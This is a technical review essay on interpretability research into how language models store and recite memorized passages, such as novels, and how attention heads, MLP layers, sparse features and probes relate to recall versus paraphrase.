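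In one test, Llama 2 had to copy a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* in which the narrator admits to "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb". With 32 token heads removed, out of 1,024 heads in total, the model wrote that he had caught himself "many times borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". It also dropped the words "not without pleasure". In a similar test with computer code, Llama 3 turned a short loop into a single line that did the same job.

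These are individual examples, and the researchers chose the number 32 because it produced paraphrases without stopping the copying completely. Pythia's paraphrase with 32 heads removed was poor, with a narrator who reread the comments and found himself in agreement with them. Llama 2's sentence is a closer copy than the word "paraphrase" suggests. The model changed the word order and a few small words but kept "opalescent light" and "fiery orb", the most distinctive phrases in the sentence. The remaining heads therefore carried more than Nabokov's idea, and a close paraphrase can still infringe copyright.

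The concept heads also passed the transplant test. Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of 80 of them from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish into Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model answered with the Chinese word for "child". Other heads carry the task instead of the word. Moving their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English. However, the same operation failed to turn Chinese answers into Italian ones.

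*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), a follow-up study of Llama 2 7B, helps explain how concept heads and token heads can work side by side. A head's weights determine which part of an activation it passes on, so the researchers added up the weights of the top 80 concept heads to make a filter. They tested it on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word to the result should be Beijing. Raw activations gave the right answer 47% of the time, and filtered ones 80%. A filter made from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". The same activation therefore contains both the meaning and the spelling of a word, and different heads read different parts of it. Either filter worked for making nouns plural, perhaps because "cows" differs from "cow" in meaning as well as in spelling.

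### Features that languages share

A head handles thousands of different words, so it can't show which concept a model is using at a given moment. For that, researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation $h$ from a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f a_f(h)\, d_f$$

Each direction $d_f$ is called a feature, the number $a_f(h) \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder is called "sparse" because it may use only a few features at a time. For Gemma 3 4B, whose activations are lists of 2,560 numbers, Qian and Scherrer used a dictionary of 262,000 features, of which about 100 to 150 were active at once. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing, as single neurons often don't. They identify that thing by reading the texts that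 activate the feature most.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a related tool, which approximates the model's MLP layers with 30 million sparse features. They used circuit tracing to follow how these features activate one another as the model produces an answer. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that looked multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every language.

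The researchers also suppressed the features for "opposite" and put in features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in whichever language it was writing. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that track the language of the prompt changed only the language of the answer. So the model does use these features, whatever the exact overlap. However, the synonym features needed six times their normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes.

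To see how widely features are shared across languages, researchers compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported that the overlap grows with the length of the text, which could mean that stray activations unrelated to meaning are piling up. An informal check suggested otherwise, because the last sentences of translated paragraphs overlapped more than the first sentences, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences overlapped less.

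Translation changes the words, the language and often the alphabet all at once. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, separated these by using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Karne took 300 sentences and measured the overlap between two sets of active features $F$ and $F'$ in Gemma 3 27B as

$$J = \frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|}$$

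which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. These are the averages over all layers:

| What differs between the two sentences | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

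If each sentence activated 15 features, a score of 0.39 would mean that the two shared about eight, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. A good part of the model's internal state therefore stays the same when the wording changes completely. But by the same arithmetic, a simple paraphrase in English would replace three or four of the 15. The features don't divide neatly into pure meaning and pure wording, and even in the layers with the most overlap, an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase scored only 0.57.

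Researchers usually have a language model write a short label for each feature, such as "violent content". Karne also found that features whose labels describe a meaning missed that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in a reworded English sentence. The same features missed it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although the sentences were otherwise identical. The label doesn't show this, so an expert who relied on it when using a feature as evidence could mistake the feature for a general concept when it partly tracks the forms in which that concept usually appeared in the model's training data.

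Models seem to represent abstract grammar in a similar way to meaning. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that two models have features for number, gender and tense that are shared across languages. When these features were removed, classifiers that had recognised the properties did little better than chance in any of the languages. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds many features that belong to a single language, mostly in the middle to late layers. The middle of a network therefore contains language-specific features as well as many shared ones.

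### A lean towards English

Some concepts that look language-neutral may be closer to English words. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) uses the logit lens, which takes an activation from the middle of the network and converts it to a token as if it came from the last layer. While Llama 3.1 70B was writing a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the French nouns did. For small grammatical words such as "du", no English word appeared first.

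The amount of English varies between models. When the output was in Mandarin, the English equivalent turned up for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which trained on far more languages. The logit lens can only produce tokens, so a language-neutral concept might show up as English merely because English tokens are the nearest match. But Schut and colleagues also pushed models towards a topic by adding a direction to their activations. Directions derived from English sentences worked better than ones from the language the model was writing in, which shouldn't happen if the concepts were fully neutral.

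Models can develop features shared across languages even without training on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. It still had shared features in its middle layers and language-specific ones at either end. Lindsey and colleagues offer a compromise that is probably right, at least for Claude 3.5 Haiku: the features are multilingual, but they connect more strongly to English words, so English is the default output.

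Qian and Scherrer's work suggests that a model can use information that sparse features don't isolate. In Gemma 3 4B, copying a whole activation at the critical layer put 76% to 97% of outputs into English. When they instead added and removed the features that seemed to represent the languages involved, the share of English outputs stayed at its usual 0% to 5%. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations well, so poor reconstruction doesn't easily explain the failure. Failing to find a feature for a novel's wording would therefore be weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

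### From the prompt to the weights

These findings are hard to apply to copyright mainly because the text to be copied in the dual-route experiments is in the prompt, and the heads carry it from one position to another. A model that recites *Harry Potter* after half a sentence has no earlier copy to attend to, so it has to get the words from its weights. Feucht and colleagues didn't test whether removing token heads would turn that recitation into a paraphrase. It might not, since the network could store the passage in components not involved in copying from the prompt.

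Schut and colleagues studied stored facts. They asked models in several languages for the capitals of countries and found that the same layers mattered whatever the language. They also blended the activations for the same question in two languages, such as English and Dutch. The models still named the right city about as often as they did for the original questions, and mainly the language of the answer changed. This suggests that a model can look up one stored fact from several languages. But a fact like "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" doesn't depend on an author's wording, so we can learn little about novels from this result.

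*OWL* (2025), by Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, more directly tests whether a model that has memorized a book in one language can recall it in another. The researchers collected about 31,500 matching excerpts from 20 books in ten languages. The model might have seen the English books' official Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations in training, so they also made new translations into six languages with much less text online, including Yoruba, Malagasy and Tahitian.

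Given a newly translated excerpt, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the book and its author 69% of the time. When researchers hid a character's name in the excerpt and asked for it, the model gave the right name only 6% of the time. Shuffling the words of the official translations reduced its success at naming the book by 7%, so recognising a book doesn't depend much on word order.

The 69% shows that what a model has learned about a book isn't tied to the language it learned it in, but it doesn't show whether the model is remembering the plot or the wording. GPT-4o might connect the Yoruba excerpt with a memory of the plot. It might also convert the excerpt into something close to English and match that with Rowling's or Orwell's stored sentences, in which case the memory behind the answer would be verbatim. The 6% fits the first explanation a little better, since a model with good access to the original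 passage should be able to fill in the name. Comparing books that a model can recite with equally famous ones that it can't would help to decide between the two explanations.

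## Which parts of a network store a memorized passage?

Localization is the attempt to identify the weights or components responsible when a model recites a memorized passage. Finding a part of the network that held only memorized passages would strongly support the claim that networks store wording separately from concepts. Researchers have mostly found parts that a model needs for recitation but also uses for many other tasks.

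### A head that attends to rare words

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 100-token passages from its training data. They compared the 442 passages it completed perfectly with 12,422 on which it went wrong within the first eleven tokens it generated.

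They then computed gradients for both groups. The gradient for a weight $\theta$ is $\partial L / \partial \theta$, the rate at which the model's error $L$ on a text changes as that weight changes. Memorized passages had smaller gradients overall, which is unsurprising because the model already predicts them with little error. But the lower layers had a larger share of the gradient for memorized passages than for other passages, in both the attention heads and the MLP layers.

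A weight might have a large gradient simply because it matters for all text. To find weights that matter for memorized passages in particular, the researchers looked for changes that would lower this quantity:

$$-L(\text{memorized passage}) + D(\text{other passages})$$

Here $D$ measures how far the model's predictions on other passages move from the original predictions. A change scores well if it makes the model worse at the memorized passage without affecting its predictions on the others. The weights that stood out most belonged to a single attention head in the second layer. Stoehr and colleagues also tried changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed the memorized passages at least as well as changing all the weights and did less damage to the model's predictions on other passages. Changing a random 0.1% didn't work.

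The attention head that Stoehr and colleagues found attends mostly to the rarest words in the prompt. In a sign-up notice for a newsletter, these were words like "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". The correlation between how common a token is and how much attention the head gives it was −0.97. In one example, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, with a random token shortened the model's exact match with the original by 45 tokens. They suggest that the model may turn the rare words into a signature and use it to look up the passage.

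If they are right, the head works more like a book's index than its pages. "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" could be enough to identify the notice, but they don't contain its sentences. However, when the researchers used activation patching instead of gradients, other components stood out. Their printed examples are also web-page code, newsletter forms and a trademark notice from Major League Baseball, so rare words may be less useful for identifying a passage from a novel.

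When two methods disagree like this, it is hard to say which is right, because nobody knows where a trained model keeps a passage. Ting-Yun Chang, Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia designed two benchmarks for this problem. In INJ, the experimenter writes a new text into a small set of weights and checks whether a localization method can find them. In DEL, the experimenter switches off the neurons a method picks out for a memorized text and measures what the model forgets. As *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises the result, the methods can find neurons that contribute to memorization, but removing those neurons often affects other memorized texts too.

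Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, later ran one of these methods on GPT-Neo 125M and 90 memorized passages. Switching off 0.1% of the neurons lowered the model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points on the targeted text and about 9 on other text. These neurons therefore matter more for the targeted passage than for other text, but they aren't specific to it.

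### Switching off attention in the upper layers

The gradient evidence points to the lower layers, but an experiment on larger models seems to point to the higher ones. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) describes switching off the attention in one layer at a time. The experiment used six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights, and about 15,000 memorized passages for each family.

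Setting the output of attention to zero can make a model produce gibberish, so the researchers instead made every token in a given layer attend only to itself. The layer's attention heads still produced an output, but they no longer moved information between positions.

Switching off attention in the upper quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers greatly reduced recitation and hardly affected scores on standard benchmarks. Doing the same in the lower layers ended recitation almost completely but also lowered benchmark scores to chance. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the upper layers is mainly responsible for memorization, while the lower layers are crucial for general ability.

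Their mathematics helps explain why the lower layers are so fragile. Leaving out an approximation error, they show that switching off attention in a single layer changes the final token's state by at most

$$(1 + \lVert W \rVert)\, M\, (1 - \alpha)$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the share of attention that the token gives to itself, $M$ is the largest difference between its state and that of any earlier token, and $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the MLP layer can magnify a change. If a token gives itself 90% of its attention, $1 - \alpha$ is only 0.1, so switching off its attention to earlier tokens makes little difference. Each later layer can magnify the change again, so a change in the third layer of 24 can grow far more than one in the twenty-second.

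This also weakens the conclusion about memorization. A collapsed model can't recite anything, so the experiment can't show whether the lower layers store passages. In the upper layers, the problem is that exact recitation is much easier to disrupt than a benchmark score. If a small disturbance made the model get 2% of tokens wrong, it would complete a 50-token passage perfectly only 36% of the time ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$), while its score on a multiple-choice test might barely change. Menta and colleagues also counted matching tokens individually, and this number fell too. But they compared the texts position by position, so one extra or missing word would misalign everything after it.

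The models also lost some general ability. Their scores fell more on benchmarks that test language understanding, such as predicting the last word of a passage, than on those that test reasoning. The largest models lost less of their memorized text, perhaps because other layers could make up for the missing one. The researchers didn't test the MLP layers.

### What changes when a model learns one more passage

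Both of these studies used finished models, whose training data may have included a passage thousands of times. Huang and colleagues, in the paper behind the Stanford AI Lab's blog post, could control what the model was trained on. They used the paired models described earlier, only one of which is trained on some chosen passages, so any difference between the two must come from those passages. They chose 100 passages of 256 tokens each, from web pages, news, code, research papers and novels published after the original training data.

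The researchers first looked for the part of the prompt that triggers recitation. They used the patching test described for the Dursley sentence and found that when memorized tokens depended on the prompt, they mostly depended on states in the middle layers. No single state carried the whole passage. The dependencies often followed grammar. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening one, and an object on its verb.

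The reworded versions of the Dursley prompt support the same conclusion. Pythia 6.9B still produced the memorized ending when the Weasleys were "residing at four Privet Drive", but when they were "of number four, Privet Drive", it wrote that they were expecting their first child. Recitation seems to depend on a combination of cues, some of them fairly abstract, rather than on any single word in the prompt.

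Next, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the model that had seen the passages into the one that hadn't, using a 12-layer Pythia model and about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized passages. The model that hadn't seen the passages already predicted about a quarter of these tokens correctly, so general knowledge of the language accounts for those. For the other tokens, copying the state of the final layer made this model produce the right next token 85% of the time. But it almost never went on to produce four correct tokens in a row, whichever component the activations came from, so one activation can supply the next word without containing the passage.

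This set-up also let them ask whether a component had learned anything special. Suppose the researchers copy in the *output* of an MLP layer from the model that saw the passage. The other model may then produce the memorized token, but this doesn't show where the knowledge came from. So they also copied in only the layer's *input* and let the other model's own MLP layer, which had never learned the passage, do the computation. They compared the two in a ratio:

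$$R = \frac{p_{\text{input}} - p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{output}} - p_{\text{neither}}}$$

Each $p$ is how often the memorized token appears. In a hypothetical case where it appears 10% of the time with neither the input nor the output, 25% with the input and 40% with the output, $R$ is (25 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 50%. A high $R$ means that an ordinary layer does about as well as the layer from the model that saw the passage.

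$R$ was above 50% in most layers, for both attention and MLPs. Much of the recitation therefore relies on components the model had before it saw the passage. $R$ was lowest, at around 30%, in MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, all in the lower half of the network. Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store memorized information, though the ordinary components contributed to recitation there too.

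The most informative experiment is in an appendix. The researchers trained the same model again on the added passages, but allowed only some of its weights to change. In one version only the MLP layers could learn, and in another only the attention heads could. The results depended on how often the passages appeared:

- At one appearance in every 50,000 training examples, neither version memorized a passage.
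- At one in every 10,000, the version with frozen attention heads memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a model in which all the weights could change.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a model has to change its MLP layers to memorize a passage but can largely reuse its existing attention, if the passage appears often enough. However, the MLP layers have 35% of this model's weights and the attention heads only 17%, so the attention-only version might have done better with more weights to change.

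### How passages survive training

A passage that a model memorizes early in training stays memorized only if later training doesn't erase it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied this in the Pythia models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They used Prashanth and colleagues' distinction between recited passages, which are common in the training data, and recollected ones, which are rare. After excluding templates and computer code, they chose 32 recited passages, 32 recollected ones and 64 that the models hadn't memorized.

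Each training text pushes the model's weights in some direction. Its effect on the error for a passage is

$$\text{change in error} = -\lVert \Phi \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \cos(\Phi, u)$$

where $\Phi$ is the passage's gradient and $u$ is the push. The first two factors are how sensitive the passage is to changes in the weights and how large the push is. The cosine, which the researchers call alignment, shows whether the push helps. It is positive if the push makes the model better at the passage, negative if it makes the model worse, and zero if the push has no effect on the passage.

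For most of training, passages that the model would eventually recite had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with the weight update from seeing them. The alignment was about 0.25 for recollected passages and 0.18 for passages the model never memorized. So the model learns more from each exposure to a passage that it goes on to memorize.

The rest of the training data had a quite different effect. For recited passages, its alignment was negative and kept falling until the end of training, which means that this data was constantly weakening the memory. For recollected passages, the alignment stayed around zero. This may explain why a model needs to see most passages many times, because each repetition restores what the other data has weakened since the last one. A recollected passage seems to be stored in a way that the other data hardly affects, so a few appearances are enough.

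The alignment was highest in the lower layers and in the MLP layers, where it was about twice as high for memorized passages as for the others. Memory of recited passages also faded most in the lowest layers. These results agree well with Stoehr and colleagues' gradients and with the low values of $R$.

Eichin and colleagues then tested whether the weights they had identified were responsible for the recitation. In Pythia 1B, they set the most influential weights, about one in 50,000, to zero. The model stopped reciting the passages, and its error on other text hardly rose. But they had chosen the weights using the same 64 passages that they tested, so it isn't clear whether the model also lost the rest of its memorized text.

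Most of the weights the researchers set to zero were in the attention layers, even though the passages' effects were clearest in the MLP layers. The researchers then ablated whole attention heads. When they removed one head in the first layer of Pythia 1B, the model could reproduce only six of the 64 passages (five recited and one recollected). The same approach worked in the smaller models, but no single head had this effect in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

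Their work also shows that exact recitation is fragile. When they tested Pythia on the public list of passages it has memorized, it failed to reproduce between 10% and 20% of them word for word. They suspect the cause is tiny numerical differences between their hardware and software and those used to make the list. If rounding can end a recitation, so can a slight disturbance in the upper layers, which could explain Menta and colleagues' result even if those layers hold no special store of text.

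### Needed for recall, but not where the text is

A model learns passages mainly in its MLP layers but loses nearly all of them when researchers remove an attention head. These findings are compatible because ablation shows only that a model needs a component, and a component can be necessary for recall without containing the text. Similarly, a broken phone screen prevents the owner from looking at photographs that are stored elsewhere in the phone.

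An attention head in the first layer could easily be necessary in this way. Suppose it collects information about which words the prompt contains, and the MLP layers need this information to find the right continuation. Without the head, the text would still be in the weights, but the model could not look it up. The head in Pythia 1B fits this account, since removing it affected nearly all of the passages, even though they were largely unrelated. Eichin and colleagues also found that recited passages pushed the weights in similar directions, and that until about step 20,000 this similarity came mostly from attention in the lower layers. They take this as a sign that the passages share one mechanism. A component that stored the words of each passage would need to change differently for each one.

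To show that a component stores a passage, researchers need evidence that its weights contain information about that passage in particular. The frozen-attention experiment provides this. Training changed only the model's MLP weights, and the model could then recite passages it had never seen before this training, so the information it gained must have been in those weights. This is the best evidence for storage in any of these studies, but it shows only that MLP layers *can* hold a passage. When all the weights can change, some of the information may end up in the attention heads.

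Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested the same idea by swapping parts between two versions of a model. To rule out help from knowledge of language, they trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits. Halfway through training, they replaced all the strings, and by the end the models had learned the new strings and forgotten the old ones.

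They then built a hybrid from the final model's attention and the MLP layers saved just before the switch. With no further training, the hybrid predicted the old strings better than chance. The old MLP layers therefore held information about the old strings that remained usable with attention weights from a model that had forgotten them. The recovery was only partial, so the two parts aren't fully interchangeable.

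Other tests suggest that attention identifies which string the model is reading. The researchers showed the model 1,000 new strings and trained a simple classifier to identify each string from the model's activations. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time when it used the output of the attention heads, but stayed well below 50% when it used the output of the MLP layers. Many heads had also settled on fixed positions in the string, so they passed on the same information however far the model had read. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the MLP layers store the string that attention identifies.

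They turn this into a simple mathematical model. Attention condenses what the model has read so far into a short list of numbers, $q$. The memory holds a similar list, $s_j$, for each stored string $j$. The probability that the string is number $j$ is

$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{\eta\, q \cdot s_j}}{\sum_i e^{\eta\, q \cdot s_i}}$$

where $\eta$ sets how strongly the memory favours the best match. To get the probability that the next digit is a one, the model adds up $\pi_j$ over all the stored strings that have a one in that place. For example, if there is a 90% chance that this is string A, which continues with a one, and a 10% chance that it is string B, which continues with a zero, the answer is 90%. This is close to Stoehr and colleagues' idea of looking up a passage by its signature, except that there the signature consists of rare words.

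The theory also explains why models get better at memorizing. After the switch, the model learned the new strings much faster than it had learned the first set, and the largest one-layer model memorized some of them after seeing them once. The model had already learned how to identify a string and only had to store the new contents. The Stanford lab found that better-trained models memorize more. This may therefore be both because they know more about language and because they have better mechanisms for looking things up.

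Unlike novels, random strings have no grammar or meaning, so a model has to memorize every digit. With an English sentence, it can predict part of the text from general patterns in the language. The researchers also ran the swap and the classifier tests only on models with a single attention layer. A large language model has dozens, and it could well use MLP layers to help identify a passage and attention heads to help store it.

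### Do the same parts do anything else?

Even if the MLP layers hold the passages, the ablations give some reason to doubt that they do so with weights that have no other use. The first-layer head also helped the model predict ordinary text. When Eichin and colleagues removed it from Pythia 1B, the model's error on text it hadn't memorized rose by about 0.25, which means the probability it gave to the correct token fell by roughly a fifth on average.

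*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) looked at this overlap more closely in small models that had to memorize false answers. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which the researchers had given wrong answers. The model could reproduce the wrong answers only by memorizing them. It eventually did, and it could still add new numbers correctly.

The model's memorization of the wrong answers was tied to its ability to add. Early in training, it gave the correct sums for the corrupted examples, although it had never seen those sums. It switched to the memorized answers only later, and even then it still computed the correct sums internally. When Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the third of the model's four layers, they found the correct answer about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. In the last layer, the memorized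 answer had almost completely replaced the correct one.

Another model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, it must first identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush. It doesn't need Drew to recite a memorized false answer. Yet when the researchers removed the information about Drew from the model's activations, it also became worse at giving memorized answers, though less so than at answering questions it had to work out.

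They also traced the circuit for each task, meaning the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces nearly all of the model's behaviour. The circuit for recalling memorized answers appeared to contain the entire circuit for working answers out, plus some additional parts.

In the addition model, one neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, so the neuron should have been active. Before the model memorized anything, its activation for this problem was 2.07. But the training data gave the answer as 6108, and after memorization the activation was 0.18, while the neuron's overall pattern was much the same as before. The model had memorized the false answer partly by changing how a neuron it used for ordinary addition responded to this one problem.

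When Du and colleagues put the earlier activations back into the MLP layers, the model largely lost the memorized answers but still added correctly. This method requires a copy of the model from before it memorized the exceptions. Switching off the whole neuron would remove both the exception and part of the ability to add, so some researchers now look for separate directions within the weights instead of separate components.

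A false sum contradicts the rule that the model has learned, so the model has to override the correct answer it would otherwise give. But Rowling's sentences follow the rules of English, and a model that recites them can use its knowledge of grammar to fill in many of the words. The overlap is probably at least as large for a novel as for a false sum, but Du and colleagues didn't test passages of text, and their models were tiny.

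### Low layers or high layers?

The evidence that lower layers store memorized passages is stronger than the evidence for upper layers. Gradients, tests on paired models and the record of Pythia's training all support the lower layers, and these methods are used to find traces of particular passages. The case for the upper layers rests mainly on ablations by Menta and colleagues, which show what a model needs to recite a passage exactly.

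Both sets of results can be right if recall happens in stages. A memorized passage may be easiest to detect in the lower layers because that is where the model recognises the text and retrieves what it has stored, while attention in the upper layers helps determine the exact next token. Switching off that attention would then disrupt the wording without removing the passage from the weights. The addition model partly fits this explanation, since the memorized answer replaced the correct one only in the last layer.

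This account is reasonable but may not hold for every model. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families, ablating one attention head at a time and measuring how much the model's recitation changed. In every family, a small number of heads mattered for most kinds of text. The layers containing these heads were similar within a family but differed between families. Nearly all the other studies used either GPT-Neo or Pythia, which were trained on the same collection of text, so the studies' agreement about the lower layers is weaker evidence than it seems.

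Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the activations in the first layer. Later layers partly corrected for the noise, but less well for memorized passages than for others. By contrast, Stoehr and colleagues had found that memorized passages were, on average, harder to disrupt than others when a single word of the prompt was changed. This may be because changing one word leaves most of the cues that identify a passage intact, while noise distorts all of them at once.

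Memorization in image generators is similarly concentrated in the early layers. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) identifies a small set of attention heads, mostly in the first few layers, linked to memorized pictures. These heads contain 61% of the neurons that an earlier method, NeMo, had linked to the same pictures, and 77% within the first four layers. But both methods search only the attention layers, so they could agree even if much of the picture were stored elsewhere.

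Researchers could extend the frozen-attention experiment to a passage from a real novel by training two large models, one with the book and one without, and then copying only the MLP layers from the first into the second. If the second model then reproduced the passage, the text would be stored in those layers. If it produced only fragments or a paraphrase, the wording would also depend on other parts of the network.

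## Can recall be recognised from a model's activity as it writes?

A researcher might tell that a model is reciting a passage without knowing where the network stores it. They would only need to find a pattern in the activations that appears when the model recalls text but not when it composes something new. A company could use such a pattern to stop a chatbot before it repeats a page of a novel. The pattern could also help show in a lawsuit whether a disputed sentence came from memory.

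### How a probe can be right for the wrong reason

Researchers usually look for such patterns with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's activations or attention patterns. They label some examples as recalled and others as composed, and adjust the probe until it predicts the labels. The simplest probe computes

$$P(\text{recalled}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers the researchers adjust, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The language model itself doesn't change.

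Suppose an activation contains only two numbers. The first is 1 when the text is in old-fashioned English, and the second is 1 when the model is recalling that text. The recalled examples are Bible verses, with activations (1, 1), and the composed examples are new product reviews, with activations (0, 0). A probe that uses only the first number classifies every example correctly. But if a user asks for an original psalm in the style of the King James Bible, the activation is (1, 0), and the same probe wrongly classifies the psalm as recalled.

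Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and some of them reflect a text's date, its topic or how common its phrases are. A probe can use any of these properties that happens to correlate with the labels.

Something similar has misled researchers studying membership inference, the task of working out whether a text was in a model's training data. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight datasets used to test such methods. Their simple classifiers, which look only at the text and not the model, beat the best published results on all eight.

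One of the datasets, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, which the models have probably seen, with pages from 2023 or later, which they haven't. Checking whether a passage mentions a date in 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the training passages, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The best method that used a model identified 43.2%, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%.

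Several controls can expose this problem. Researchers can train another classifier on the text alone and check that the probe beats it. They can also shuffle the labels and check that the probe then does no better than chance. The most convincing control is to choose at random which passages a model trains on, and to repeat those until it can recite them. These passages then differ from the ones left out in style, date and topic only by accident. For a model that has already been trained, the closest substitute is probably to compare passages it recites with passages it doesn't from the same book.

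### Guessing and recalling

Even a probe that detects exact reproduction may not detect memory, because a model can also complete a passage by continuing an obvious pattern. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tried to distinguish recall from this kind of guessing by examining attention in three Pythia models. For each layer and each 64-token passage, they drew a grid showing how strongly each token attended to each earlier one. They trained convolutional neural networks, which are good at recognising images, to sort the grids into categories.

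They used these classifiers to test the categories. If two kinds of memorization involve different attention patterns, a classifier should quickly learn to tell them apart. They measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most examples of a category and is usually right when it names that category. With Prashanth and colleagues' categories (recitation, reconstruction, recollection and not memorized), the lowest F1 score for any category was 64.7%. The best of the 54 schemes they tried had three categories, and its lowest score was 89.0%. It still scored much higher after they corrected for three categories being easier to guess than four.

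| Category | What it contains | Layers that mattered most in Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | Memorized passages whose second half largely follows from the first | Lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 |
| Recall | All other memorized passages | The last few layers |
| Not memorized | Passages the model doesn't reproduce exactly | Middle layers |

For guessed passages, the grids often contained diagonal lines, which appear when a text repeats itself and each token attends to its earlier counterpart. For recalled passages, the most distinctive attention was to the few tokens just before the current one. Dentan and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes some tokens and uses this short-range attention to fill in the others.

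They also suggest why earlier studies disagreed about lower and upper layers. Stoehr and colleagues had found a memorization head in a lower layer, but 54% of their passages were computer code, which is often easy to guess. Menta and colleagues had disrupted recitation by switching off attention in the upper layers, where recall is most visible. This explanation may well account for those two results, but not for why Eichin and colleagues found the strongest traces of memorized passages in the lower layers after excluding code and templates.

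The classifiers often confused rare memorized passages with common ones, so Dentan and colleagues doubt that memorizing a text after a few appearances is a distinct phenomenon. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since they looked only at attention. Eichin and colleagues found that rare and common memorized passages behave differently during training, and the difference could lie in the MLP layers.

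The classifiers may also have succeeded partly by recognising features of the text. Whether a passage counts as a guess depends on how much its two halves overlap, which can be checked without a language model. The separation between recalled and non-memorized passages is more interesting, because no such rule about the text defines it. But the classifiers could still have used style to tell these passages apart, because much of Pythia's memorized text is licences and boilerplate.

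### Predicting a recitation before it starts

The classifiers in *Guess or Recall?* use the whole passage, including the part the model is supposed to recall. A warning system would have to work before the model writes that part. In *ISACL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) gave Llama and Mistral models excerpts from well-known fiction and recorded the models' activations before they wrote anything. The researchers averaged the last layer's activations over each excerpt and trained a classifier to predict whether the model's continuation would closely match the book.

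The classifier was right between 91.88% and 95.05% of the time, depending on the set-up. However, the researchers ranked the continuations by how much they overlapped with the real text and kept only the top and bottom of the ranking, so this accuracy applies to clear cases and not to a page that is half Rowling and half invention. The classifier might also have learned to recognise famous books, which would predict copying quite well without detecting any recall. The researchers found it harder to predict when a model would copy a book's events and characters in different words, although a word-for-word filter is least useful for this kind of copying.

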